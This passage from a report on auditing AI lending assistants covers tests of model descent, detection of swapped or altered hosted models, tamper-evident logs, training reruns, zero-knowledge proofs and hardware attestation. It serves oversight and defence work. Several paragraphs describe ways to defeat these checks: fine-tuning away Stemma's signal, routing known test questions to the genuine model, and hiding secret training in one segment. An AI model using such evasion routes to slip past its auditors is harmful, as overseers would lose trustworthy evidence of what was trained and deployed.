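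The features that researchers found in the base model are a good place for an auditor to start, but their labels may be out of date. A feature that responded only to rural addresses in the base model might contribute to refusals in the lending assistant, and the auditor would have to repeat the experiments to find out.

A base model's activations can also give some indication of how it will respond to bad training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict differences in alignment scores after narrow fine-tuning from models' activations on test questions before it. But the models' average scores usually changed significantly, so the predictions are more useful for choosing test questions than for replacing the test.

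For now, an audit of the parent remains most useful as a list of faults to look for in its descendants.

### Using the order of the training data

None of this helps if the auditor has the wrong parent model. The vendor may have lied about the parent or relied on someone else's mistaken documentation. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that checking the parent by comparing both models' answers to the same questions can mislead, because independently trained models with similar training data sometimes behave more alike than a model and its real derivative.

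One test of whether a model was derived from another looks for traces of the order in which the original model saw its training examples. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so this order is random and an unrelated model could match it only by luck. During training, a model gradually forgets earlier examples as it learns later ones, and it ends up assigning slightly higher probabilities to the later ones. A model derived from it inherits some of this pattern, while a model from a separate training run has no connection with that order, even if it learned from exactly the same texts.

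In this invented example, an auditor takes five texts from the developer's records and measures the loss of the vendor's model on each. A lower loss means the model assigns the text a higher probability.

| Position in the developer's training run | Loss of the vendor's model |
|---|---|
| 1st | 3.4 |
| 2nd | 3.1 |
| 3rd | 2.9 |
| 4th | 2.6 |
| 5th | 2.2 |

The order of the losses exactly matches the order of training. Five texts can appear in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. If the models are unrelated, each order is equally likely, so the chance of a perfect match is 1 in 120, or 0.8%. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong from unrelated models.

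Real results are much messier, so the researchers use Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of texts and d is the difference between a text's position in training and its position when ranked by probability. A perfect match gives ρ = 1. With five texts, swapping two neighbours gives Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.9. Of the 120 possible orders, one is a perfect match and four have one such swap, so the chance that a random order gives ρ of 0.9 or higher is 5 in 120, or 4.2%.

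In the researchers' tests of unmodified models, the correlation was typically only between 0.001 and 0.1, because most of the variation in loss comes from how predictable each text is. Such a small correlation is meaningless with five texts but not with a million. For unrelated models, ρ√n roughly follows a standard bell curve, so a correlation of 0.01 gives these results:

| Texts tested | ρ√n | p-value |
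|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 3.2 | 0.0008 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | about 10⁻²³ |

The auditor needs only about a tenth as many texts if they also measure each text's loss under an unrelated model and subtract it, because this removes much of the variation in how predictable the texts are.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from two families with public training data, Pythia and OLMo. The adaptations included training on preferences and averaging the weights of several fine-tuned versions. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six models. Four of those six were Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters, and three of the four had a much higher loss on the original training data than their parent, so fine-tuning had damaged them considerably.

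The test also exposed a documentation error. Researchers often use pythia-2.8b-deduped, whose name and documentation indicate that its developer removed duplicates from the training data. The model's losses instead matched the order of the training data with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. The error seems to have been unintentional, but an auditor who trusted the label would have examined the wrong dataset.

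An auditor can work without the derived model's weights or token probabilities, because they can estimate the probabilities from the words it produces. But the model must be able to continue arbitrary text, which a locked-down lending product may not do. Working only from text that a model has already written is much harder. One method needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another needs only a few hundred, but the developer has to repeat the last part of its training run on reshuffled data. In small models, this second method stopped working after fine-tuning on as little as 1% of the original amount of data.

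The bigger obstacle is that somebody has to supply the developer's training examples in the order the model saw them. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a secretive developer could disclose the order of only some examples, such as its Wikipedia pages. This seems reasonable, since that order has little commercial value. The auditor would also need evidence that the order dates from the training run. Otherwise, a developer who wanted to claim a rival's model could sort the pages by that model's loss on each one and present the result as its own training order.

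### Two tests that need no training data

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions to test whether one language model descends from another. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, where scholars work out which copy came from which by looking at the variants they share. Mistakes that two models share are more informative than shared correct answers, since any good model may know the right answer.

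Stemma starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public set of exam questions. It keeps those on which the suspected parent prefers the same wrong answer in most orderings of the options, and on which an unrelated model seldom gives that answer. It then picks 40 of these, favouring those where the parent most clearly prefers its wrong answer. The auditor puts each of the 40 questions to the suspected descendant with the options in four orders, and counts how many of the 160 answers match the parent's. In one example, a Qwen model and its instruction-tuned version agreed on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen model agreed on 10.

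The researchers tested 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. At a threshold where 1% of unrelated pairs counted as matches, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs. The best of four earlier methods detected 19.4%. In separate tests that included changes to system prompts, retrieved documents and sampling settings, Stemma's detection rate was 93.5%, which is encouraging for an auditor who can reach the vendor's model only through the bank's configuration.

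These results also bear on whether to treat a model and its adapted versions as one model or many. Stemma selects unusually stable mistakes, so they don't represent a model's behaviour in general. But it is striking how often they survive the kinds of adaptation that can remove most of a model's refusals.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, start with a list of possible parents instead of one suspect. They give every model about 100,000 unfinished sentences and record the next token. The more often a candidate's token differs from that of the model under investigation, the greater its distance from that model. The procedure then works like this:

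1. Find the candidate with the smallest distance relative to the others.
2. Shuffle the distances among the candidates many times, to see how often chance alone would produce such a close match.
3. If chance would rarely do so, move that candidate into the "provenance set" and repeat with the rest.
4. Stop when no remaining candidate stands out.

When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set contained both in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 candidates. Given enough sentences, the set provably includes every true ancestor with a probability the user chooses, such as 95%.

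That guarantee limits only how often the set misses an ancestor. The set can also include models that aren't ancestors, although this was rare in the experiments. The proof also assumes that the true ancestors are the candidates with the smallest expected distance from the model. A model's grandparent is usually less similar to it than its parent is, so the proof doesn't strictly cover grandparents, even though the method often found both. If the real parent isn't among the candidates, perhaps because it is a closed model, the set could include another of the parent's descendants instead.

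| | Training-order test | Stemma | Provenance set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed from the suspected parent | Training examples in order | Scores for each possible next token | Text output |
| Needed from the derived model | Token probabilities, or text to estimate them from | Text output | Text output |
| Fine-tuning | p-value of at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six of more than 40 cases | 87.8% detected at a 1% false-positive rate, for all adaptations together | Both ancestors found in 96% of cases, among 50 candidates |
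| Merging | Some averaged models, included in the result above | Some merged models, without separate results | Possible in principle, but the main benchmark covers models labelled as fine-tuned |
| Distillation | No test of whether a student came from its teacher | Finds the student's base model, not its teacher | Counts the student's base model as its parent |
| Main assumption | The developer shuffled the data and kept the true order | Nobody has tried to defeat the test | The ancestors are the closest candidates |

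The accuracy figures aren't directly comparable, because each group used its own models and its own measure of success. The provenance sets, for example, come from models with at most 3 billion parameters.

None of the three tests has been shown to identify a student's teacher. If the vendor had trained the assistant on another model's written recommendations, a descent test could correctly identify the assistant's base model but reveal nothing about the model that wrote them. The tests could still help with hidden traits, because an auditor who knows which model was the teacher can check whether the teacher and student share a base.

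### When someone wants to hide the parent

Stemma's results depend on nobody having tried to defeat it. The researchers allow for a vendor who knows roughly how the method works, but not for one who alters the model or filters the auditor's questions. Stemma uses only questions that the parent model gets wrong, so a vendor could fine-tune its model on MMLU with the correct answers, and the model would no longer match its parent. The researchers suggest drawing the questions from several sources or from a private collection, but they haven't tested how well this would work against a determined vendor.

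An auditor can therefore use Stemma to catch an honest mistake, but shouldn't use it to clear a vendor who had a motive to cheat. Zhang and colleagues say its scores should not be the sole basis for attribution or enforcement, partly because people could use them to support false accusations.

The training-order test may be harder to evade, since the models it came closest to missing had lost much of their quality. But those were ordinary models from a public website, and someone trying to evade the test might find a way to do so with less loss of quality.

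### Searching through a thousand candidates

A false-positive rate of 1% is low if the auditor has one suspected source model, but it becomes a problem when the auditor doesn't know where a model came from and compares it with every available model. The table assumes that none of the candidates is related to the model and that the errors are independent.

| Unrelated candidates | Expected false matches at 1% | Chance of at least one |
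|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 10 | more than 99.99% |
| 2,700 | 27 | practically certain |

Suppose the true parent is also on the list of 1,000. With Stemma's detection rate, the auditor can expect about 0.88 true matches and 10 false ones, so only about 8% of the matches would be right. The false matches are also likely to include models from the same few families, which would make them look more convincing.

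The 1% corresponds to six false matches among 672 unrelated pairs, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.9%. At those rates, 1,000 candidates would produce between 3 and 19 false matches.

The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of any false match among 1,000 candidates below 1%, the auditor needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for each candidate. A sample of 672 pairs is too small to establish such a rate. The auditor can calculate the rate for the training-order test, whose p-values of 10⁻⁸ are well below the threshold. But the test would require the ordered training data of all 1,000 models, and hardly any developers publish theirs.

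Qiu and colleagues found the same problem in earlier methods that check each candidate separately. When the true parent was missing from the list, those methods wrongly flagged more models as the list grew. Comparing all the candidates at once kept the set of flagged models small in the main experiments, which used lists of up to 100 models.

The bank's regulator is in a much better position, because the vendor has named a parent and the auditor only has to check that one. If 90% of vendors name the right parent (an invented figure), a match on Stemma raises the probability that this vendor did so to 99.9%. A failure to match lowers it only to about 53%, because the test misses 12% of related models, so the auditor should ask for the vendor's records before accusing it of naming the wrong parent.

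### What a match leaves out

A match also leaves open how the two models are related. Stemma counts a base model and its chat version as related whichever one the auditor starts from, so a match doesn't show which came first. Two models that different vendors fine-tuned from the same parent could also match. If the developer made the June model by training the March model further, both reflect the order of the same pretraining data, and the auditor might not be able to tell from a test based on that order which one the vendor used.

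A match also doesn't show the order of the vendor's steps. The vendor might have fine-tuned the assistant on loan files before or after training it to refuse harmful requests. The parent and the data would be the same either way, but the assistant would probably refuse fewer harmful requests if the loan files came last, since fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken earlier safety training. The vendor could also have compressed the model before or after the fine-tuning.

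Most importantly for the bakery, descent tests don't reveal which data went into the adaptation. The models in the retraining experiment all have the same parent, so they should all pass the same descent test, yet leaving out the district's files halved the refusals.

If the vendor hands over its loan files and the order in which it used them, the auditor could in principle run the training-order test on that stage too. With 5,000 files and a correlation of 0.1, ρ√n would be about 7, which is strong evidence. But the test only checks the files the vendor discloses, and the result would look much the same if the vendor had also used 500 others.

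## Records that show what was trained and what is running

The bank can't see which model is answering its requests today, which is a more basic problem than the undisclosed loan files. It reaches the lending assistant through an API, an interface that lets the bank's software send text to a model on someone else's servers and receive an answer. The answer comes with a model name, but as Wu, Ying and colleagues point out in *Ventor-QTest* (2026), that name is only the host's claim.

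They divide the claim into five parts: the model family, the version, the numerical precision of the weights, the settings for generating text, and how the API works, such as how it formats tool calls. A host can change any of these and keep the name. The bank's prompts, documents and tools can change too, but the bank controls those and can keep its own record of them.

### How often hosted models change

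Some changes are accidents. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which modified system prompts reached users of Grok on X. In the same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Hosts make other changes to save money, such as compressing the weights or sending some requests to a smaller model.

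The best count comes from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, each one model offered by one host, for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers looked for large, lasting shifts.

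The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Almost all (34) affected models with downloadable weights, where customers might expect more stability. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked about some of the changes, two hosts replied that they couldn't share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly. Without the hosts' confirmation, nobody can say how many of the 37 were real, or whether they involved the weights or only the software that runs them.

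This kind of monitoring costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, and in laboratory tests it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. But it works only if the host reveals token probabilities, which 23% of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, did.

### Comparing a live service with a reference model

An auditor who can see only text can put the same prompts to the live service and to a trusted copy of the model, then test whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this by lining up pairs of answers and counting the positions where they have the same character. They then calculate a distance:

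Distance = matches between two reference answers + matches between two live answers − 2 × matches between one of each

Each term is an average over many pairs of answers. If all three averages are 20, the distance is 20 + 20 − 40 = 0, as expected when the models are the same. If two reference answers still match in 20 places on average, but two live answers match in 26 and a live and a reference answer match in only 15, the distance is 20 + 26 − 30 = 16. To judge whether chance could explain this, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two piles and count how often the distance is at least as large.

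In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models, using the weights Meta had published as the reference. Eleven differed from the reference, even though the test allowed for two common levels of numerical precision. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Azure, Deepinfra and Together's endpoints passed every test, and Perplexity's failed every one. (One of the researchers co-founded Together, though the researchers say they showed no host the results before publication.) Some endpoints were as far from the reference as an entirely different model would be, though a different output distribution isn't necessarily a worse one.

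Unofficial resellers may be worse. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited 24 endpoints from three popular resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without the makers' regional restrictions. Eleven endpoints failed a check of whether their answers matched the advertised model's style. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API, but about 37% through the resellers. A bank with a proper contract is unlikely to buy from such a reseller, but researchers do. The team found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers, so some published findings about a named model may describe a different one.

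Dishonest hosts are harder to catch if they swap the model on only some requests. Honest hosts also differ from one another, because they choose their own sampling settings and hidden system prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026) found that once an auditor allows for these differences, two earlier tests using 200 queries have no chance of detecting a host that diverts 10% of requests to another model.

Its own method distinguishes an unusual setting, which shifts all the answers together, from a substitute model, which produces a few answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. The auditor adjusts for the general shift, then counts the unlikely answers that remain. With 200 requests, the method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments, with false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits of any honest endpoint. It detected nothing in one experiment, where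 the substitute was the previous version of the same model.

That method requires the advertised model's weights, which the lending assistant's developer does not share. The method in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) needs only text from a trusted endpoint. The auditor repeatedly asks both that endpoint and the service being audited to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours, because each model has its own pattern of choices. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five cents. But a changed system prompt or sampling setting can also trigger an alarm, and the auditor can't tell from text alone whether the model, the prompt or the sampling setting changed.

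Compression can be even harder to detect from text. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish four models' answers from those of their compressed versions, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. Asking a model what it is doesn't help either, because the models could often give their family name but not their size or precision, and a system prompt could make them give another name. Hosts can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. A bank can make this harder by testing with real loan applications.

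The bank has no trusted second copy of its assistant, because the vendor fine-tuned the model and only one company hosts it. The bank's best reference is the assistant's own past answers, so it has to collect them before anything changes.

### How many answers a comparison needs

Suppose the bank wants to know whether an update has raised the assistant's refusal rate from 10% to 15%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the change, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of applications it needs to run through each version is approximately:

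n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to the 80% power. The calculation is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 applications for each version. The number depends heavily on the size of the change:

| Change in the refusal rate | Applications needed for each version |
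|---|---|
| From 10% to 30% | about 60 |
| From 10% to 15% | about 680 |
| From 10% to 11% | about 14,700 |
| From 10% to 15%, but only on the one request in ten that the host diverts | about 58,000 |

Repeating the test every month raises the chance of at least one false alarm in a year to 46%. A stricter monthly threshold brings the chance back to about 5% but increases the 680 to about 1,200.

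The bank can detect changes with far fewer runs by choosing borderline cases. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues tested services on inputs where two first tokens were almost tied, so that a tiny change in the model could change which one came first. This cost a thirtieth as much as the next-cheapest method that uses only text output. The bank could keep a few applications that the assistant refuses about half the time. If an update raises the refusal rate on one of these from 50% to 75%, about 55 runs of each version are enough to detect it. These cases show that something has changed, but the bank still needs a representative sample to learn how the change affects borrowers.

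### A log for one loan decision

Even a perfect test for changes wouldn't explain the bakery's refusal in March. For that, the regulator has to rebuild the assistant as it was on the day, which requires a log like this:

| What the log should contain | Who has it |
|---|---|
| The application exactly as the model received it, including text read from scans | Bank |
| The system prompt, and the passages of lending policy that the software retrieved | Bank |
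| Every call to a tool, and what the tool returned | Bank |
| The exact version of the vendor's model and of its parent, with their numerical precision | Vendor and developer |
| The sampling settings and the random seed | Whoever hosts the model |
| The recommendation, the written reasons and any chain of thought | Bank, if the host provides them |
| The loan officer's decision, with the time and any departure from the recommendation | Bank |

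The seed is the number the software uses to make its random choices. *DiFR* (2025) notes that fixing the seed makes generation nearly deterministic, so an auditor with the weights and seed could nearly reproduce the original answer. The match may not be exact, because different hardware can produce slightly different numbers.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a log that covers a model's whole life cycle. One of their examples is a bank's mortgage assistant that recommends an unsuitable product to a customer. Software writes the technical entries. Training software records when fine-tuning starts and ends, which version of the dataset it uses, and the model's test scores. Deployment software records when a version goes live, which customers get it, and every change to the prompts, sampling settings or retrieval.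 The software that serves the model records requests and answers, along with any safety filters they trigger.

People write the remaining entries. A manager might approve a dataset or a release, waive one of the usual checks, or state that the company has the right to use certain data. Each entry gives the person's name, their reasons and what the decision covers. Ordinary engineering logs often omit these details, so a bank may know that a model went live in March but not who approved the release.

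To show that this is practical, Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small Python library that connects to common training and serving software. They demonstrated it on example components but did not try it in a working bank or hospital. They leave open how auditors would use such a log and whether keeping one would change staff behavior. For each request and answer, the library's serving component keeps only a hash (a short code computed from the text) and at most a brief preview. This protects customers' privacy, but the regulator couldn't use it to rerun the bakery's application. The bank would need to store the full text separately, with stricter access controls.

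Storage is a weak reason not to keep these records. *Large-scale conversational data auditability via cryptographic commitments and hash-chained audit-ledger verification* (Ortiz-Gárces, Palacios and colleagues, 2026) describes a log of nearly 4 million records of conversations with language models. The full text took up about 12 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick, and the records that held only hashes took up about 1.5 gigabytes. Scanned bank statements are larger, but at 5 megabytes per application, 10,000 applications would need only 50 gigabytes.

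### Making records hard to alter

The bank has an obvious motive to tidy up its log after a complaint. Hashes make this detectable. A standard method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file produces a completely different code. In practice, nobody can construct a second file with the same code. In a hash-chained log, each entry also includes the hash of the entry before it. This invented example uses shortened hashes:

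| Entry | Previous hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March: version 7 of the lending policy goes live | none | 7c1e |
| 9 March: the assistant recommends refusing the bakery | 7c1e | a940 |
| 10 March: a loan officer refuses the loan | a940 | 3fd2 |

If someone changes "version 7" to "version 8" in the first entry, that entry's hash might become 52b8, which doesn't match the 7c1e recorded in the second entry. Correcting the second entry changes its hash too, so every later entry would also have to be corrected.

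But the bank controls the whole log, so it could make the change and then recompute every later hash. Ortiz-Gárces and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't detect this unless someone stores a hash from before the change where the bank can't alter it. If the bank sends its latest hash to its regulator every evening, the regulator can catch any later change to the entries that hash covers. The regulator would receive 64 characters a day and no customer data.

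However, hashes can reveal short entries. If a recommendation can only be "approve", "refuse" or "review", anyone can hash all three words and see which one matches. Ortiz-Gárces and colleagues also tested a version that mixes a secret key into each hash. This prevents guessing, but an auditor then needs the help of whoever holds the key.

The vendor can use hashes to commit to its training data without showing it to anyone. It builds a Merkle tree by hashing each of the 5,000 loan files, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains. If the vendor publishes that final hash before training, it can later prove that a particular file was in the set by revealing that file and 13 hashes, while keeping the other files private.

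A digital signature adds the identity of whoever vouches for a record. The developer signs the hash of its model file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A vendor that downloads a 140-gigabyte model can recompute the hash in minutes and check whether the file has changed since the developer signed it. The signature doesn't show that the model is good, and someone who stole the key could sign a different file. It also does little for the bank, which can't hash the weights because it never receives them.

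A bill of materials lists everything that went into a product. For the lending assistant, it would name the parent model, the loan files and the compression method, with a version and a hash for each. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues, 2024) shows why software should be able to read such lists. Wang and colleagues looked for models that relied on PLIP, a medical imaging model whose training data came partly from a collection in which investigators later found images of child sexual abuse. They spent more than 60 hours reading papers and documentation by hand and found four. They propose a standard record for each model that names its parents, so that a program could trace the descendants and warn their owners. They had published more than 50 such records by the time of the paper.

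None of these methods shows that a record was true when someone made it. A hash shows only that the record has not changed since then. If the vendor hashes and signs a list of 5,000 files after training on 5,500, every check will succeed. A hash-chained log will also look intact if the bank's software never recorded an event.

### Rerunning part of the training

A verifier can test whether the vendor's list is true by repeating some of the training. The developer or vendor keeps a training transcript, which contains the data in the order it was used, the code, the settings, the random seeds and copies of the weights saved at regular points in the run. The verifier starts from one of these copies, trains as far as the next one and checks that the resulting weights match it.

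*SciCheck* (2026) describes a recent version of this. The trainer divides the run into short segments and publishes a Merkle hash of the saved weights after each pass through the data. The verifier then reruns segments chosen using a random number that nobody could have known beforehand, such as the hash of the next block in a public blockchain. Because the trainer can't predict which segments will be checked, it can't forge only the ones that won't be. After the draw, it can delete the saved weights for the segments that weren't chosen, which saves a lot of storage.

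Suppose the vendor trained on 500 secret files in one block that makes up 9% of the run, and made false entries for the whole block. A verifier who repeats 32 randomly chosen segments has a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, since 0.91³² is about 0.05. If the run has 1,000 segments, the verifier repeats only 3.2% of the training.

A vendor could hide the extra training in a single segment by claiming that ordinary training in that segment caused the weight changes that actually came from the secret files. Rerunning 32 randomly chosen segments out of 1,000 would then have only a 3.2% chance of catching it. But the weights would probably change unusually far in that segment, so the verifier should also rerun the segments with the largest changes.

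Even when the trainer is honest, rerunning the training doesn't exactly reproduce the result. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant figures, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics chips often add numbers in an unpredictable order. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that these differences can build up during training until the final model behaves differently. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), two short fine-tuning runs with the same seed and settings had the same losses for two steps and began to diverge at the third. Checking training in short segments limits the problem, but the verifier still has to tolerate some mismatch, and a dishonest trainer can exploit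 that tolerance.

The verifier also sees the data and the weights, so the trainer has to trust the verifier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests doing the rerun in a data centre that both sides trust. For a small fine-tuning job, an ordinary confidentiality agreement may be enough. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning run on clinical data with a separate implementation of the training software and compared the two at 42 points, with a laptop as one of the machines. A bug in the original software is unlikely to recur in a check that uses different software.

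Published reruns have so far involved models much smaller than the largest ones. The study of same-seed runs also rebuilt the pretraining of a 150-million-parameter model from its developer's public scripts. A leading model may have thousands of times as many parameters, and even 3% of a $100 million training run would cost $3 million.

### Proving it without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof lets the trainer convince a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. The trainer commits to the data and weights by publishing hashes or similar codes, then produces a file that the verifier can check quickly. Making a file that passes this check for a false statement is practically impossible, so the verifier has to trust only the cryptography and the software that implements it.

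These proofs take a long time to make. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that one earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of a modest image classifier. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduced the work by training only a small set of added weights, as many vendors do. Its proofs took about 17 seconds per step, or 31 seconds with twice as many added weights, and a laptop could check the final proof in under a fifth of a second. If the lending assistant's vendor trained on one loan file per step, the proofs for 5,000 files would take about 23 hours at the faster rate, which is slow but tolerable for something a vendor does twice a year. Proving the pretraining of a large model this way remains impractical.

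Liang and colleagues avoid the training process altogether and prove only how well the finished model does on a test:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as the difference in the model's error between two groups of applicants.
2. The developer commits to its weights.
3. The auditor reveals the test cases, which are too late for the developer to train on.
4. The developer runs the test and proves the score.

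For a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. This is the largest of these demonstrations, but it proves nothing about which data the model was trained on. The proof covers a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, which may behave slightly differently from the original.

Neither proof shows that the vendor later used the same weights in its product. To show that, the host would have to prove each answer separately. According to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, this takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too slow for ordinary use. A regulator examining a disputed loan can wait that long, so the method might still be suitable there if the host had committed to the weights before March and still had them.

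### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. When the program starts, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a key built into the hardware. The bank can check that signature and compare the hash with that of an approved version of the software. If the software also hashes the model's weights as it loads them, the bank can learn which model is answering without the developer having to reveal the weights.

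Cai and colleagues consider such hardware promising because it slows a model down much less than zero-knowledge proofs do. The overhead also depends little on the model's complexity, so the method suits large models. But the host has to own suitable chips and agree to use them. The verifier has to trust the chip's maker and the chip's defences against physical tampering, which matter because a dishonest host has the machines in its own building. The approved software may also contain mistakes. An attestation of the weights doesn't cover the system prompt unless the software hashes that as well.

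Attestation can also cover training. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), the verifier checks that the record of a training run came from an approved program, using either signed attestations or a zero-knowledge method. It then confirms that the final weights belong to that record and recomputes a sample of the updates. Combining the methods makes sense because a forger would have to defeat both the hardware and the recomputation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also considers having chips save signed snapshots of the weights during training, which it estimated in mid-2025 to be one to five years away.

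| Method | What the verifier has to trust | Scale shown so far | Cost | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial rerun | Its own computers, and an unpredictable choice of segments | Outsiders rebuilt the pretraining of a model with 150 million parameters | The share of the training that it repeats | Rounding differences; rare forgeries; the verifier sees the data |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The cryptography and the proof software | Fine-tuning of a small set of added weights | 17 to 31 seconds per step | Too slow for pretraining |
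| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score | The same | 13 billion parameters, main operations only | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | Doesn't show how anyone trained the model |
| Hardware attestation | The chip's maker, its physical security and the approved software | In principle, any model that fits on suitable chips | Much less than zero-knowledge proofs | Physical attacks; the host must have the right chips |

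### What a regulator could require now

A regulator could already require the bank to log each decision in full and send a daily hash of the log to an outside party. The bank could also rerun the same borderline applications every month and compare the results with the answers it saved when it accepted the product. These measures use ordinary software, and most are within the bank's control.

The vendor could supply a signed bill of materials for each version and commit to its loan files before training on them. Because the vendor's fine-tuning job is small, an auditor could rerun all of it instead of a sample, if the developer gives access to the parent model. The rerun would have a good chance of exposing the 500 extra files, but the auditor would first need a few repeated honest runs to learn how much the results normally vary.

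The bank mainly needs the developer to use version names that always refer to the same weights and settings, and to give notice before those change. The US Food and Drug Administration is also concerned about third-party updates of this kind and has asked about them in medical devices. A large bank could write these terms into a contract, but a small vendor may not have the bargaining power to get them from its supplier.

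Hardware attestation is reasonable to require where the host already has chips that support it, and could become a condition for renewing contracts elsewhere. Zero-knowledge proofs of training are too new and slow to require generally. A zero-knowledge proof of a test score would be worth trying with a developer that refuses to give auditors access to its weights.

The developer should also have to keep old weights after an update, because without them the regulator can't reproduce the bakery's refusal, even with a complete log. Storing a copy of a model with 70 billion weights takes only 140 gigabytes.

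## What regulators can demand, and what evidence each decision needs

The regulator in the bakery case can now show that the postcode raised the chance of refusal, and that the vendor's loan files caused about two thirds of the effect. Telling the bank to fix the assistant takes less evidence than fining the vendor, and the same findings wouldn't justify taking the developer's model off the market.

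The table covers five decisions that a regulator of AI products may have to make.

| Decision | Internals | Training | Adaptation | Deployment | Do current methods supply the facts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a use | Optional, if tests cover the use well | Whether the test cases were in the training data | Test results for the adapted version | Error rates in the exact configuration | Mostly, for a narrow use, though overlap with the training data usually stays unknown |
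| Order a correction | Useful for finding causes to test | Needed if the fault began there | The added data and the parent model | Logs good enough to reproduce the fault | Yes for prompts, documents and small fine-tuning jobs, rarely for pretraining |
| Withdraw a model and its derivatives | Ideally, whether the derivatives share the faulty mechanism | Whether the fault dates from pretraining | A list of the derivatives | Where each one is running | Partly: tests can check a suspect but not find every derivative |
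| Act on unlawfully used data | Not needed | Proof that the developer used the data | Which later models learned from the data or from the first model's outputs | Which products rely on those models | Yes with honest records or planted markers, otherwise rarely |
| Assign responsibility | Not needed | What the developer knew and disclosed | Who changed what, and when | Who chose the configuration and approved the decision | Partly: experiments can separate causes, but not settle who was at fault |

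None of these decisions strictly requires anyone to understand the model's weights, though looking inside can help an investigator to choose what to test.

### Correcting, withdrawing and assigning blame

A regulator can order the bank to correct the lending assistant without explaining the fault. It could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the district, and tell the bank to get the gap in refusal rates below 2 percentage points by any method. If about 20% of applications are refused, measuring the gap with a margin of error of 2 points takes about 3,100 runs for each district.

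The regulator should address the order to the bank, because a vendor that only cleaned up its loan files would leave about a third of the postcode's effect in place.

Withdrawing a model is easiest when one company hosts it and can switch it off. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall the copies, and the regulator may not know which products contain them. Tests of whether one model descends from another can't reliably find all of those products, and may miss a model trained on the withdrawn model's answers.

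The penalty for using data unlawfully can be severe. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo company Everalbum to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. Everalbum had collected those photos itself, but a regulator that suspects a language model's developer of using someone else's articles would first have to prove that the developer used them.

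Deleting a model also destroys evidence. If a court ordered the March model deleted because of those articles, nobody could rerun the bakery's application on it. The court could instead let an independent body keep a sealed copy for investigations, though the owner of the articles might reasonably object.

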